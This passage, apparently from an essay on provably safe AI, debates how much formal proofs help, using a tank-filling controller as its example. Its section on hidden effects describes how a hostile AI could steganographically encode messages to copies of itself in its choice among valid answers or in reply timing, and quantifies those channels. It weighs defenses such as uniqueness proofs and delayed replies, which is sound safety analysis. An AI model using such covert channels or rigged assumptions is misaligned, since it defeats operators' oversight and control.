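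Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof moves the problem, and whether that helps depends on where the problem ends up. With the tank, it moves from a program nobody can trust to a page of assumptions that engineers can write and test themselves, which is close to the direct analysis of threats that Hatfield-Dodds prefers. If the AI also writes the world model, the move doesn't help, because the world model is untrusted too.

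Nobody knows how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions fails. Murray and van Oorschot expect that some value remains but know of no way to measure it. Part of the value they describe comes from writing the proof, because people have to study the system closely and often find defects. When an AI writes a proof that nobody reads, the operators don't get this benefit. A hostile designer can also make the safety of the whole system depend on an assumption that the designer expects to fail.

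### Hidden effects in verified answers

Another criticism is that a very capable AI could hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. It might use *steganography*, concealing a message in harmless-looking content, to pass instructions to another program or a copy of itself.

The risk grows with the number of acceptable answers. If k answers satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ k bits of information. At level 8, the tank's rule allows any flow from −1 to 2. Steps of 0.01 give 301 possible flows, or about 8.2 bits per command. At one command per second, a day of commands could carry about 89 kilobytes.

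Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. This is the most convincing of the defenders' replies, because the designer can no longer choose among answers. An honest designer and a hostile one would have to deliver the same answer, and if that answer is harmful, the fault is in the specification or the model. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would instead limit the amount of information in the choice. That is weaker, because even a choice that carries little information can be harmful. If a specification allows 1,000 designs, choosing one takes only about 10 bits. If one of those designs exploits an error in the model, a random choice would be harmful one time in a thousand, but a hostile designer could pick the harmful design every time.

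The tank's commands are easy to make unique. The specification can require the fastest permitted filling up to level 9, rounded down to the nearest 0.01, which leaves one correct flow for each reading. The controller could still send signals by withholding commands, but the watchdog would close the valve and the operators would notice. The program itself is harder to make unique, because countless programs implement the same rule. The proof can also take many forms, but once the proof checker has accepted it, the operators can delete it and keep only the verdict.

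One commenter on Ammann's post asks what share of economically valuable work allows a proof of uniqueness, but nobody in the discussion gives a figure. Another points out that the AI could also send information through the time or energy it takes to answer. If a reply can arrive in any one of 60 seconds, its timing can carry up to 5.9 bits, several times as much as the answer itself. The operators can close the timing channel by holding every reply until the minute is over.
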